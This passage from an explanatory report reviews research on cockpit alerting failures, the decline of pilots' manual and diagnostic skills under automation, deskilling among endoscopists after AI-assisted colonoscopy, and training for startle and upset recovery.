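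The alerts were more misleading than those on Air France 447, where the stall warning was genuine. But an aircraft can hardly be flying too slowly and too fast at once, so the contradiction was a clue that the data were bad. The captain could also compare his erratic instruments with the first officer's. Chandra and colleagues noted that this check sometimes helped captains in the accidents they reviewed.

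The Qantas crew had other advantages. They flew in daylight, and the captain was in his seat from the start. Their aircraft did not stall, and they could fly level between the two sudden descents. So the comparison does not prove that the Qantas crew would have saved Air France 447.

### What an alert has to do

Mumaw, in *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents* (2017), lists five functions for alerts and the displays around them. They have to get the pilots' attention, show what has changed and how urgent it is, and point to the right action. If several actions are needed, they have to make clear which comes first. They should also help pilots carry out the action and show whether it has worked. The alerts on Air France 447 were much better at getting the pilots' attention than at the other four functions.

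Mumaw analysed 46 airline accidents and serious incidents between 1998 and 2014 and found that alerting failed in some way in 42 of them. Some events involved two hazards, so he counted 54 failures in all.

| What went wrong | Number of failures |
|---|---|
| There was no alert, or it malfunctioned | 17 |
| Pilots did not notice the alert | 11 |
| Pilots did not understand it | 6 |
| Pilots chose the wrong action | 16 |
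| Pilots gave it too low a priority | 0 |
| Pilots chose the right action but performed it badly | 4 |

In just over half of these cases, the pilots either had no alert or did not notice the one they had. That is a good reason to add missing alerts and to use sound as well as a visual signal, since all three low-speed alerts that crews missed were visual only. But another 16 failures occurred after pilots knew there was a problem. In four of the six accidents involving excessive bank, for example, the pilot rolled the aircraft further from level.

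Mumaw found no case where the main failure was giving an alert too low a priority, which counts against the idea that ranking alerts would solve most of the problem. But his study ended before the 737 MAX accidents, and crews who chose the wrong action might have chosen better with clearer priorities. He also looked mainly at accidents, so we can't tell from his figures how often pilots responded well to the same alerts.

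Many of the gaps arose from the way manufacturers added alerts over several decades. In the early 1980s, Boeing moved alerts about failures of aircraft systems onto a central display. Alerts about the flight path, such as low speed or excessive bank, remained a mixture of voices, lights, sounds and symbols. Mumaw thinks manufacturers left them that way partly because they assumed pilots were already watching the flight path closely. On the 737, the same type of horn could mean either that the cabin was losing pressure or that the aircraft was not set up for take-off. Boeing added a light to distinguish the two warnings in 2011, six years after an accident exposed the problem.

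An alert can also include the action to take. In 2016, Boeing developed a bank warning with guidance on how to steer, which addresses the mistake of rolling the wrong way. A pilot who has only seconds can respond to this guidance faster than to a description of the fault.

However, a specific instruction is dangerous if it is wrong. Sarter and Schroeder tested this in 2001 with 27 pilots, who flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Some had a display that showed where ice was forming, others had one that showed what to do, and a third group had neither. Accurate information from either display improved performance. When the information was wrong, both groups did worse than pilots with no aid, especially the group that had received instructions. The flight director on Air France 447 may have had a similar effect.

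It therefore makes sense for designers to give pilots instructions when the aircraft can check the data behind them, and otherwise to show which readings are in doubt. On Air France 447, the computers had enough information to display a message that the airspeed was unreliable, and that message would have been enough to point the pilots to the right procedure.

### Showing how hard the automation is working

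Norman's answer to masking was continual feedback. He wanted an autopilot to tell the crew when it was correcting more than usual, much as a first officer might mention that the aircraft kept pulling to one side. In 1989 he wrote that any competent programmer could add such a check for a control wheel or a fuel tank, but that the next fault would be in a different system and have slightly different signs. Detecting faults in general would require a computer that understood how the aircraft's systems affected one another, and Norman did not think anyone knew how to build that yet.

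Even without a general solution, designers could show how much of the autopilot's control authority is in use, with a mark at the limit. In the earlier example, the crew would have seen that the 10 degrees of wheel was half of what was available, and that it was growing. After Air France 447, BEA suggested that showing the angle of attack, the aircraft's energy and its safe limits together would help pilots make sense of a stall warning in time to act on it.

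Some experimental evidence supports giving pilots better feedback, although few experiments reproduce a real cockpit emergency. In 1999, Sklar and Sarter tested whether pilots in a simulator noticed unexpected changes of autopilot mode. Some pilots had only the usual visual display, while others felt a vibration on the wrist, either in addition to the display or in place of it. Pilots who felt the vibration detected more of the changes and responded faster, and it did not interfere with their other visual tasks. This is useful evidence that vibration can reduce mode confusion when the display already shows the new mode but pilots don't look at it. It would not help a pilot who doesn't know what the new mode will do.

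In a 2016 study of fuller explanations, Mercado and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to manage a group of unmanned vehicles with a computer that recommended plans. The least transparent display showed the basic plan, the second added the reasoning behind it, and the third also gave the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. The volunteers performed better with more transparency, without responding more slowly or having a heavier workload. In a 2022 review of 17 studies, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir also found that transparency had promising effects on performance and on people's understanding of the situation, generally without extra workload.

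These results are encouraging, but the volunteers were choosing between two plans with information suited to that choice, which is much easier than taking over a falling aircraft. Pilots in an emergency may have to read an explanation while flying by hand, with several alarms sounding. Research on transparency would be more useful for certification if it tested the same display during a sudden, unfamiliar failure and counted how many crews diagnosed the failure in time.

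### When more information gets in the way

The usual objection to transparency is that pilots have limited attention, and reading each extra line on a display takes time away from watching the flight path. On Air France 447, the pilot monitoring turned to the messages, as he had been trained to do, but they were little help and he missed the start of the climb. Norman acknowledged this danger, and thought that attempts at feedback often irritated people as much as they informed them, like "a nagging, 'back-seat driver'". He was especially critical of systems in which each instrument had its own alarm and fixed limit.

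Good feedback often replaces several poor messages with one useful one. The Air France crew needed to see the loss of speed data at the top of the display, with its long list of consequences grouped underneath or held back until the aircraft was under control. An indicator of how hard the autopilot is working would also take little attention in normal flight, because pilots would need to look at it closely only when the autopilot approached its limit.

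A computer that hides secondary messages might still hide the one that matters, especially if it has misidentified the fault. The Qantas 72 crew found the contradiction between two alerts useful, and if the system had hidden one of them, the error might have been more convincing. Pilots should therefore be able to call up the hidden messages.

### Recommendations and rules since 2019

The NTSB compared the MAX accidents with Air France 447 in its 2019 recommendations, because in all three accidents a single fault had produced several alerts and the crews had struggled to find the right response. It quoted an FAA team that had reported in 1996 that the number and variety of secondary warnings in some aircraft made it difficult for crews to identify the main failure.

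In recommendation A-19-15, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop design standards for diagnostic tools that would make failure indications clearer and help pilots see which came first. In A-19-16, it asked the FAA to require those tools on airliners once the standards were ready. The FAA does not appear to have published such standards. In Europe, BEA had already asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for cases like Air France 447. The NTSB reported that this recommendation was closed by February 2019, with the response graded "partially adequate".

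American rules already covered some of this. The alerting rule, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires alerts to help crews identify a problem and determine what to do about it (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2013). Crews must be able to understand the alerts even when there are several at once, and an alert must stop when the condition that caused it has ended. On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, and on the MAX accident flights, the stall warning continued although the aircraft were not stalled. But the FAA did not require the MAX to meet every part of the rule, because the MAX was a new version of a much older aircraft.

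Congress went further in section 116 of the 2020 certification act. From 27 December 2022, the FAA could not certify a new airliner unless its alerting system distinguished between warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew prioritise their actions. The requirement covers part of what the NTSB wanted, but only for new designs. It would also have affected the 737-7 and 737-10, MAX versions the FAA had not yet approved. In December 2022 Congress exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the 2020 act, and attached two conditions for the MAX.

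The first is an extra check on the angle of attack. When two vanes disagree, pilots can tell that one is wrong, but not which one. Boeing's new system estimates the angle from other flight data and compares the estimate with both vanes, which should make it possible to reject the faulty reading. The second is a way for pilots to shut off a false stall or overspeed warning. This would have spared the MAX crews a distraction, but a crew could also silence a genuine warning that they mistook for a false one. The two changes therefore work best together, because the extra estimate helps pilots judge whether a warning is false before they shut it off.

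The deadlines depend on when the FAA certifies the 737-10. New MAX aircraft must have both features starting one year after certification, and within three years of certification airlines must have them on all the MAX aircraft they fly. The FAA had not certified the 737-10 by the end of 2025, so airlines will not have to finish the retrofit before 2029.

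## Do pilots lose the skills they need when automation does the flying?

A good display can show a pilot what has failed, but the pilot may then have to fly without the automation. Airline pilots seem to retain basic aircraft-handling skills fairly well after years of automated flying, although they fly less precisely if they have not practised recently. They have more trouble with the mental work that automation usually does, such as tracking the aircraft's position and working out which instrument is wrong. The evidence that these weaknesses exist is stronger than the evidence that automation caused them.

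### Control, scanning and thinking

Hand-eye control means moving the controls by the right amount at the right time. Instrument scanning means reading speed, height, heading and attitude often enough to catch a small error before it grows. The mental work includes navigating, planning the next few minutes and spotting failures.

A pilot can practise one of these abilities without the others. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but keeps the flight director on moves the controls by hand, yet can follow the steering bars and neglect the other instruments. Flying without the bars, which pilots call "raw data" flying, requires the pilot to scan the instruments properly. Even then, the flight management computer may be doing the navigation.

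Bainbridge expected unused skills to decay, and a 1971 experiment suggests that some decay much faster than others. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the pilots' control and scanning held up surprisingly well, but their mental skills, such as recalling the steps of a procedure, had worsened significantly.

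This is fairly direct evidence of forgetting, because the researchers knew how well the pilots could fly before the break. But those pilots had stopped flying altogether. Airline pilots fly regularly and watch the automation at work, so they may forget less.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (climbing away instead of landing) with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

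All 16 pilots had practised raw data flying thoroughly early in their careers, but only two still practised it even sometimes. They still usually stayed on course and held their altitude. Their clearest weakness was in the missed approach, when a lot happens quickly. They strayed more than 10 knots from 2 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director on, and from 12 of 32 with it off.

The researchers then took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All of them had learned this older method, but none still practised it.

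| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Start the missed approach at the right point | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after the missed approach | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error. The pilots still knew how to operate the equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four of them read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

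The researchers also secretly disabled the alerts for three instrument failures, then caused the failures. Pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but often did not follow up. When the pilot's own altimeter was wrong, five of the 16 never compared it with the others in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Most then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

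Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. Forgetting is a good explanation for the navigation errors, because everyone had learned the method and nobody practised it. It explains the pilots' trouble with instrument failures less well, since three of the 16 pilots did not report much early training in puzzling instrument readings. Pilots whose airlines covered such readings in refresher training did no better, possibly because that training used only a few familiar failures.

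About every two minutes, the experimenters also asked pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots were not thinking about it 20 percent of the time with full automation, compared with 7 percent in raw data flying. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following what the automation was doing and so lost the habit of doing it themselves. But some people may be less attentive with or without automation, and 16 pilots are too few to tell which explanation is right.

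### Recent practice and total experience

If disuse makes pilots worse, those who have hand-flown recently should fly better. Ebbatson tested this with 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-cost airline in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009). Each pilot flew a simulated approach in cloud, with a crosswind and one engine shut down, followed by a missed approach. They had no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Ebbatson and colleagues published findings from this work in 2010.

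The pilots had flown between zero and 10 manual approaches in the previous month. Those who had flown more of them held their speed more steadily. The correlation was about 0.44 after allowing for total flying hours, so recent practice accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation between pilots on this measure. Total flying hours had no detectable relationship with any aspect of performance.

Ebbatson examined more than 70 measures, and about four of them would probably have looked significant by chance. Twelve were significant, and in all twelve, more practice went with smaller errors or less control activity. But pilots who fly well may choose to hand-fly more often, which would produce the same pattern even if practice had no effect.

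Long-haul pilots have little choice about getting less practice, because they make fewer landings. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared two groups of pilots at a large European airline. The airline scheduled nearly all of them for the test instead of asking for volunteers, who might have been unusually confident. The autopilot failed after a missed approach, and the pilots had to fly a second approach on raw data.

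| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed outside licence limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The captains had over four times the first officers' experience but flew less accurately. They were also 20 years older and flew the Airbus A340, which is much heavier than the first officers' A320. The first officers' latest simulator sessions had included hand-flying, while the captains' had concentrated on decisions. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap in accuracy.

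In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets, in four groups. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted accuracy better than anything else they examined. Recent practice was a stronger predictor than total experience or time since flight school. Long-haul first officers generally had more difficulty than short-haul ones, according to a passage quoted in *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory from RASG-PA, the regional aviation safety group for the Americas. Rank therefore cannot explain the whole difference between the fleets.

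Random selection made these pilots more representative of their airline, but they were not randomly assigned to long-haul flying, and the two fleets flew different aircraft. Ebbatson's pilots all flew the same type, but could partly choose how much they practised. Because the two approaches have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion, it is fairly likely that lack of recent practice reduces precision. To establish this, researchers would have to randomly assign pilots to different amounts of hand-flying and test them before and after, which none of these studies did.

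Pilots may misjudge how much their manual skills have declined. In Ebbatson's sample, 77 percent thought that flying automated aircraft had made these skills worse. But Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, found that 30 airline pilots flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for their licence. Haslbeck and colleagues note that those pilots had overrated their own performance.

### Does skill loss matter if flying is getting safer?

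The strongest argument for automation is the accident record. RASG-PA calls it "undeniable" that new cockpit technology has reduced the rate of fatal accidents, and cites Airbus figures comparing generations of aircraft. Automation isn't the only reason for the decline, because newer aircraft differ in other ways and training and air traffic control have also improved. But it would be hard to argue that airlines should go back to flying everything by hand.

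Pilots may also recover lost skills quickly. In a 2011 master's thesis quoted by RASG-PA, Puentes reports that pilots regained up to 75 percent of their proficiency after as little as five minutes of practice. That could help a crew with an hour to prepare for a landing, but not one with only a few minutes, like the crew of Air France 447.

Accident rates can fall even as pilots lose skills. Suppose automation cuts accidents from 10 to 2 in every 10 million flights, and better-practised pilots would have prevented one of the remaining two. Automation would clearly be worth having, but skill loss would still contribute to half of the remaining accidents.

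Figures from real accidents are harder to interpret. According to the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, loss of control in flight killed 75 people in three accidents in 2021, more than any other type of accident. IATA found manual handling errors in half of the loss-of-control events it analysed. Pilots can mishandle an aircraft for many reasons, including surprise or a wrong diagnosis, so this figure doesn't show how many crews lacked practice.

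In several of the accidents described earlier, precise control was not the main problem. Neither the Lion Air 610 crew nor the Air France 447 crew found the procedure they needed. Those failures resemble the weaknesses in mental skills that Casner and colleagues found more than the small deviations measured on an approach. So pilots who hand-fly only by following the flight director may get little practice at the skills they would need most.

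### How much hand-flying airlines allow

Flight data from three large airlines showed that pilots flew manually for less than five minutes per flight on average, according to RASG-PA. At five minutes per landing, the long-haul captains in the 2014 study would have flown by hand for about 17 minutes a month, and the short-haul first officers for about 83.

Airline policy restricts some manual flying. In an IATA survey of 5,650 respondents, 62 percent of those from Latin America and the Caribbean said their airline did not allow and support manual flying without limitations, and 70 percent said it did so within specific limits. Those limits could exclude manual flying in bad weather, in heavy traffic or when pilots are tired. Only 14 percent reported recent manual flying during climb and descent. RASG-PA also wants airlines to address pilots' fear of being punished for deviations during practice,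 which flight data monitoring systems can flag.

### What regulators recommend

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises US airlines to permit and encourage hand-flying on passenger flights. It recommends that pilots at least periodically fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially an entire flight. It also recommends practising with different combinations of automation, including with the flight director and autothrottle both off. This fits Casner and colleagues' finding that following the flight director probably isn't enough to keep a pilot's instrument scan sharp.

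The FAA leaves the decision whether to hand-fly on each flight to the captain, who should consider the weather, traffic, time of day, crew experience and condition of the aircraft. It advises against blanket rules such as never hand-flying at night. It also opposes quotas, such as 10 hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The studies of pilots suggest that more recent practice is better, but they don't show how much is enough.

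Without a minimum, however, pilots can seldom practise even when their airline's policy encourages it. Long-haul relief pilots are especially likely to get too little practice, so the FAA wants airlines to give them regular time at the controls, though none of this advice is binding.

The FAA still listed the circular as active in October 2025, and the US pilots' association AOPA was recommending it to operators of turbine aircraft in May 2026. RASG-PA repeated much of it in 2024. It also asked airlines to give particular attention to crews of wide-body aircraft and to tolerate more variation in the flight data of pilots who are practising.

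### Practising with passengers on board

Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. The crew chose to fly the approach by hand with the flight director on, but did not select the mode that would prompt them to descend, so the aircraft was slightly too high. They switched off the flight director and continued on raw data. The pilot let the speed fall too far, and the tail hit the runway, causing substantial damage. Investigators considered his manual flying inadequate.

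The accident is an argument against practising with passengers on board, but it also shows why pilots need the practice. A sensible compromise is to practise when the workload is low and stop as soon as the approach goes wrong. In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, the few pilots who strayed too far from the approach path quickly noticed and climbed away.

Practice in easy conditions prepares pilots only partly for an emergency, though. Simulators let them practise harder cases without risk, but the pilots in the 2014 study had only four simulator events a year. Pilots therefore need practice both in flight and in simulators.

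Pilots can practise some of the mental work without switching off the automation. Crews are already expected to check the computer's descent point with a rough calculation of their own, and to compare a new course with the chart. These checks add almost no risk to the flight. But Casner and colleagues doubted how far people can improve at following a system that seldom fails. They thought that practice on computer-based simulators might also help.

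### A test among endoscopists

In medicine, AI software took over part of a skilled task within months, which offers a comparison with flying. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the software was on only on some dates, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after its introduction.

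| Examinations | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Unaided, in the three months before AI | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| Unaided, in the three months after AI | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| With AI, in the same later period | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

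This was an observational study without a comparison group of centres that never used AI, so something other than AI could have lowered the doctors' unaided detection rate. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the unaided rate before AI, although randomised trials have generally found that AI increases detection. A change in patients or workload could explain both falls. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may instead have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

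Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience would also be unlikely to lose much of their skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors became less motivated and focused without the AI. That would be a change of habit more than a loss of ability, and it might be easier to reverse.

In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may sensibly shift their attention to other parts of an examination when a tool reliably handles one part. They thought this became unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The researchers who ran the study replied that it was designed to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

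A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no such decline over three years. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the study covered more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, and endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas got better even without AI. But the study took place at a single centre, and the research team included developers of the software.

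*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter published in February 2026, drew a less reassuring conclusion from the same data. Endoscopists had found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and the letter suggests that the software may distract them with trivial growths. Such distraction would be a problem with using the AI and would not show that doctors lose skill when it is off.

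Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Such practice raises the same difficulty as hand-flying with passengers on board. If the AI does help, doctors practicing without it will miss adenomas in some patients that it would have found.

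## What training prepares pilots for a takeover they do not expect?

Pilots who have practised the standard version of a failure many times can still struggle when it occurs in an unfamiliar form, as Casner, Geven and Williams found with 747 pilots. Less predictable practice seems to help. In one small simulator experiment, nine of ten pilots who had practised with varied, unexplained failures landed on the runway after a new combination of faults, compared with two of ten who had practised the same kinds of failure in a predictable order. The evidence for techniques meant to calm startled pilots is weaker, and one technique made pilots' first responses worse.

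### What the pilot has to know

Pilots need to know how the automation behaves when it is working, because otherwise they can mistake a fault for normal behavior. They also need to know how it can fail and which sensors it depends on. The Lion Air pilots had no way to learn any of this about MCAS.

Disconnecting a system may also remove a useful function. The 737's cutout switches, for example, disable the pilots' own electric trim. Disconnection may also change how the aircraft flies, as when an Airbus A330 loses its stall protection.

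The FAA's *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017) recommends that airlines teach pilots about mode confusion, protections that change when systems degrade, and unexpected disconnections of the autopilot or autothrottle.

### Choosing the right procedure

A pilot can know a procedure perfectly and still not recognize that it applies. Au (2005), in *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, tested this with 16 Boeing 737 pilots at a large US airline. He told them he was studying cockpit alerts, so they had no reason to review the procedures beforehand. Each pilot sat in front of a poster of the flight deck with the airline's checklist handbook. Au described a normal flight, added signs of a failure, and asked the pilot to talk through the response. He excluded one pilot who guessed the study's purpose.

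The hardest of the five failures was an engine surge, with banging noises and a high exhaust temperature. Only one of the 15 pilots went straight to the right checklist. Those most concerned by the bangs chose the checklist for fire or severe damage, while those who focused on the temperature chose one for overheating. Across all five failures, Au counted 23 wrong choices and attributed 20 of them to pilots focusing on a single sign.

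Two pilots who had chosen the wrong checklist for a failed engine start noticed their mistake because the checklist included steps to prepare for a single-engine landing, and they were still on the ground. Another pilot read the irrelevant steps aloud and skipped them until he reached the one that shut down the engine. Checking whether the steps fit the situation is a useful habit that instructors could teach.

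The pilots did much better with a runaway stabiliser, for which only one chose the wrong checklist. This fits Boeing's belief that pilots would recognise unwanted trim, but Au's description of the failure left out the false stall warning and conflicting speed readings that the MAX crews faced.

The pilots worked from a poster, which cannot shake or make a noise, and had no colleague to consult, so some failures may have been harder to identify than in an aircraft. But the pilots were under no stress, which should have made the task easier.

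### Memory items

Pilots need regular review to retain memory items, the emergency steps they learn by heart. Chandra and colleagues describe US military training in the 1970s, in which pilots reviewed every memory item at least three times a month and took a test on all of them at least monthly. A pilot who failed could be suspended from flying. According to Au, airline pilots typically studied theirs only before a proficiency check, every six or twelve months.

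The number of checklist steps pilots have to remember varies widely. In 2014, Burian counted these memory items in the checklists of 11 operators and found totals from 1 to 87. Several operators had between 20 and 30. One airline had ten memory items for a runaway stabiliser on the 737 Next Generation, the model before the MAX. British guidance from 2006 allows at most six memory items, and preferably no more than four, while the FAA advises a limit of three.

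The more steps a pilot has to remember, the less likely the pilot is to get them all right. Suppose a pilot has a 95 percent chance of remembering each step correctly, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting every step right is about 86 percent for three steps and about 60 percent for ten. The 95 percent is an invented figure, and stress would probably lower it.

Working from memory can also be slower than using a checklist. Au cites a study of emergency descents in which crews who used the checklist reached a safe altitude sooner than crews who relied on memory. Some of the crews relying on memory forgot to extend the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend quickly. In a 1997 study described by Chandra and colleagues, crews with a short reference card took longer than crews working from memory, but made fewer errors and received higher ratings from instructors.

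Pilots also add their own steps to checklists. Some of Au's pilots would have waited three seconds before restarting an engine to let excess fuel clear, a practice he called a folk belief from their military flying. Four would have used the electric trim against a runaway stabiliser, a step not in the checklist. Au counted this as an error, although one pilot said it had stopped a real runaway. On the MAX, the same step would have helped. Added steps can sometimes improve on the checklist when the pilot understands the system, but they may waste time or make things worse if the pilot is mistaken about how it works.

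Memory items suit a few failures that are easy to recognise and need the same response every time. Even an ordinary checklist may fit a real emergency poorly. Burian's *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* drew on interviews with pilots and simulator observations, and found that many of the designers' expectations about how crews would use checklists were wrong.

### Practice that pilots cannot predict

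In 2018, Dutch researchers tested an alternative to predictable drills on 20 airline pilots. The pilots flew a moving simulator of a light twin-engine aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them.

The researchers divided the pilots into two groups of ten, mostly at random. Both groups flew 14 short exercises, spending about 30 minutes at the controls, and practised engine failures and a jammed rudder. One group knew what would fail and repeated each type of exercise several times in a row. For the other group, the researchers mixed the exercises and varied the wind, the timing and the side of the failure. Before each new pair of exercises, they told these pilots only that something would go wrong, then explained the failure after the first attempt.

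All the exercises involved the same principle, that an aircraft turns and rolls towards the side with less engine thrust. The pilot can counter this with the controls, but these become less effective as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, with one engine at full power, they can no longer hold the aircraft level, and adding power on the good engine makes the roll worse.

In the main test, the right engine gradually lost power during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had not practised landing with this combination of failures. They could land by keeping the speed up, or by using little power and descending more steeply.

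| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to identify a false airspeed reading in a separate test | 118 s | 136 s |

The throttle settings suggest that the pilots with varied practice understood the principle better. Three pilots in the other group made the roll worse by adding power as they lost control of it.

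The false airspeed in the last row had nothing to do with uneven thrust, and the difference between the groups on that failure was small enough to be due to chance. Varied practice helped pilots apply what they had practised to a new situation, but there was no clear sign that it improved their diagnosis of failures in general.

The groups were small, and the pilots took the test soon after practising, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. But both groups had the same amount of practice, which makes this unusually good evidence for a change that would add no simulator time. Unpredictable practice is harder, and pilots took longer to identify failures during the exercises. An instructor who judged the training by how smoothly it went might therefore prefer predictable practice, even though it was less effective.

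### Methods for managing startle

Pilots can also learn a short routine for the moments after a shock. Many of the same researchers tested one called COOL in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020). The pilot calms down with a deep breath and relaxed shoulders, observes and calls out the basic instrument readings, outlines what the problem might be, then leads by making a plan and acting on it.

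Twelve airline pilots learned the routine and another 12 did not. All 24 practiced with failures, then flew four startling scenarios, including a bird strike that set off a false stall warning. The researchers scored them against a list of appropriate actions.

| Part of the response | Average score with COOL | Average score without COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the aircraft under control | 55% | 78% |
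| Diagnosing the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Making safe decisions | 60% | 34% |

The pilots who used COOL made better decisions but were no better at diagnosing problems. In one scenario, heavy cargo slid towards the tail and forced the nose up. None of the 24 pilots worked out the cause, but five of the 11 COOL pilots the researchers could score chose to fly higher for safety, compared with one of 11 in the other group.

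However, the COOL pilots flew worse at first. Although the researchers had told them to control the aircraft before starting the routine, five of the eight with usable recordings in the cargo scenario began calling out readings while the nose was still too high. They may have been unusually keen to use a routine they had just learned, but the time this took could matter in a real upset.

A follow-up study, *Easy as ABC* (Piras, Landman and colleagues, 2023), tested a simpler version on 25 airline pilots. ABC stands for aviate, breathe, check, and it puts control of the aircraft first. Pilots rated it more useful than COOL in the cargo scenario, but it had no significant effect on their stress, mental effort or choice of flap setting. With 13 pilots in one group and 12 in the other, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also didn't measure immediate control the way the COOL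 study had, so it can't show whether the new order solved that problem.

Some pilots don't use methods for managing startle and surprise. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019), in *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method*, added one to an airline's regular simulator training. Pilots were supposed to look slowly from the side window across the instruments to the other pilot. Only seven of 38 did so, and many thought the method unsuitable for the scenario or for real flights.

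A European project with airline pilots had more encouraging results. EASA reports that pilots who used the project's technique were better at collecting information after an unexpected event, but needed more repetition for a lasting effect. Landman and colleagues point out that these pilots were concentrating on carrying out the technique properly, so the experiment did not test whether they made better decisions. Gillen told the Flight Safety Foundation that, in a separate study of startle training for airline crews, trained crews did equally well in a high-altitude and a low-altitude scenario, which he took as a sign that the training worked in a range of situations. At high altitude, success depended most on identifying the problem.

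At least one airline's pilots already use a method for recovering from startle and surprise on real flights. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 239 of them in *Recovery from startle and surprise*. Pilots generally felt better prepared and less stressed, and 39 percent had used the method in a real event. One reason they gave for not using it was the urge to act quickly. The method is therefore hardest to use when it would help most, which Vlaskamp and colleagues call the "startle paradox". The survey recorded pilots' opinions of the method and did not measure how well they flew.

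A pause to look around is therefore most promising when the aircraft is stable and the crew has time to think. If the aircraft is rolling or stalling, the pilot has to stop that first. Training in these methods should include practice at telling the two situations apart.

### Upset prevention and recovery training

Loss of control generally begins with an upset, which is an unintended departure from the way an airliner normally flies. An airliner is usually said to be in an upset when its nose is more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, when it is banked more than 45 degrees, or when it is within those limits but flying at an unsuitable speed.

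Regulators strengthened upset training after accidents such as Air France 447 and the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. The Colgan captain responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up, and 50 people died. Congress then required upset training, and US airlines have had to provide it since March 2019.

Pilots study aerodynamics and then use a full flight simulator to practise flying by hand at low speed and during departures and arrivals, handling unreliable airspeed readings, and recovering from upsets and full stalls. The FAA wants more emphasis on prevention than in older courses, which mostly taught pilots to recover from fully developed upsets. The pilot monitoring learns to call out a deviation early and to step in if the other pilot does not correct it. Instructors also run realistic scenarios without telling pilots that an upset is coming.

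Pilots have to practise recoveries in darkness and cloud. In a study of 18 accidents and incidents in which pilots lost track of the aircraft's attitude or energy, the pilots had no view of the ground or horizon in 17. Older courses often taught recoveries in clear weather, when pilots could look outside.

Stall practice in a simulator works, at least in the short term. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2022), in *Negative transfer of training*, gave 40 airline pilots 30 minutes of it, and the pilots improved on nearly every measure. But they expected the test they took before and after the practice, and there was no untrained group for comparison, so part of the improvement may have come from repeating the test.

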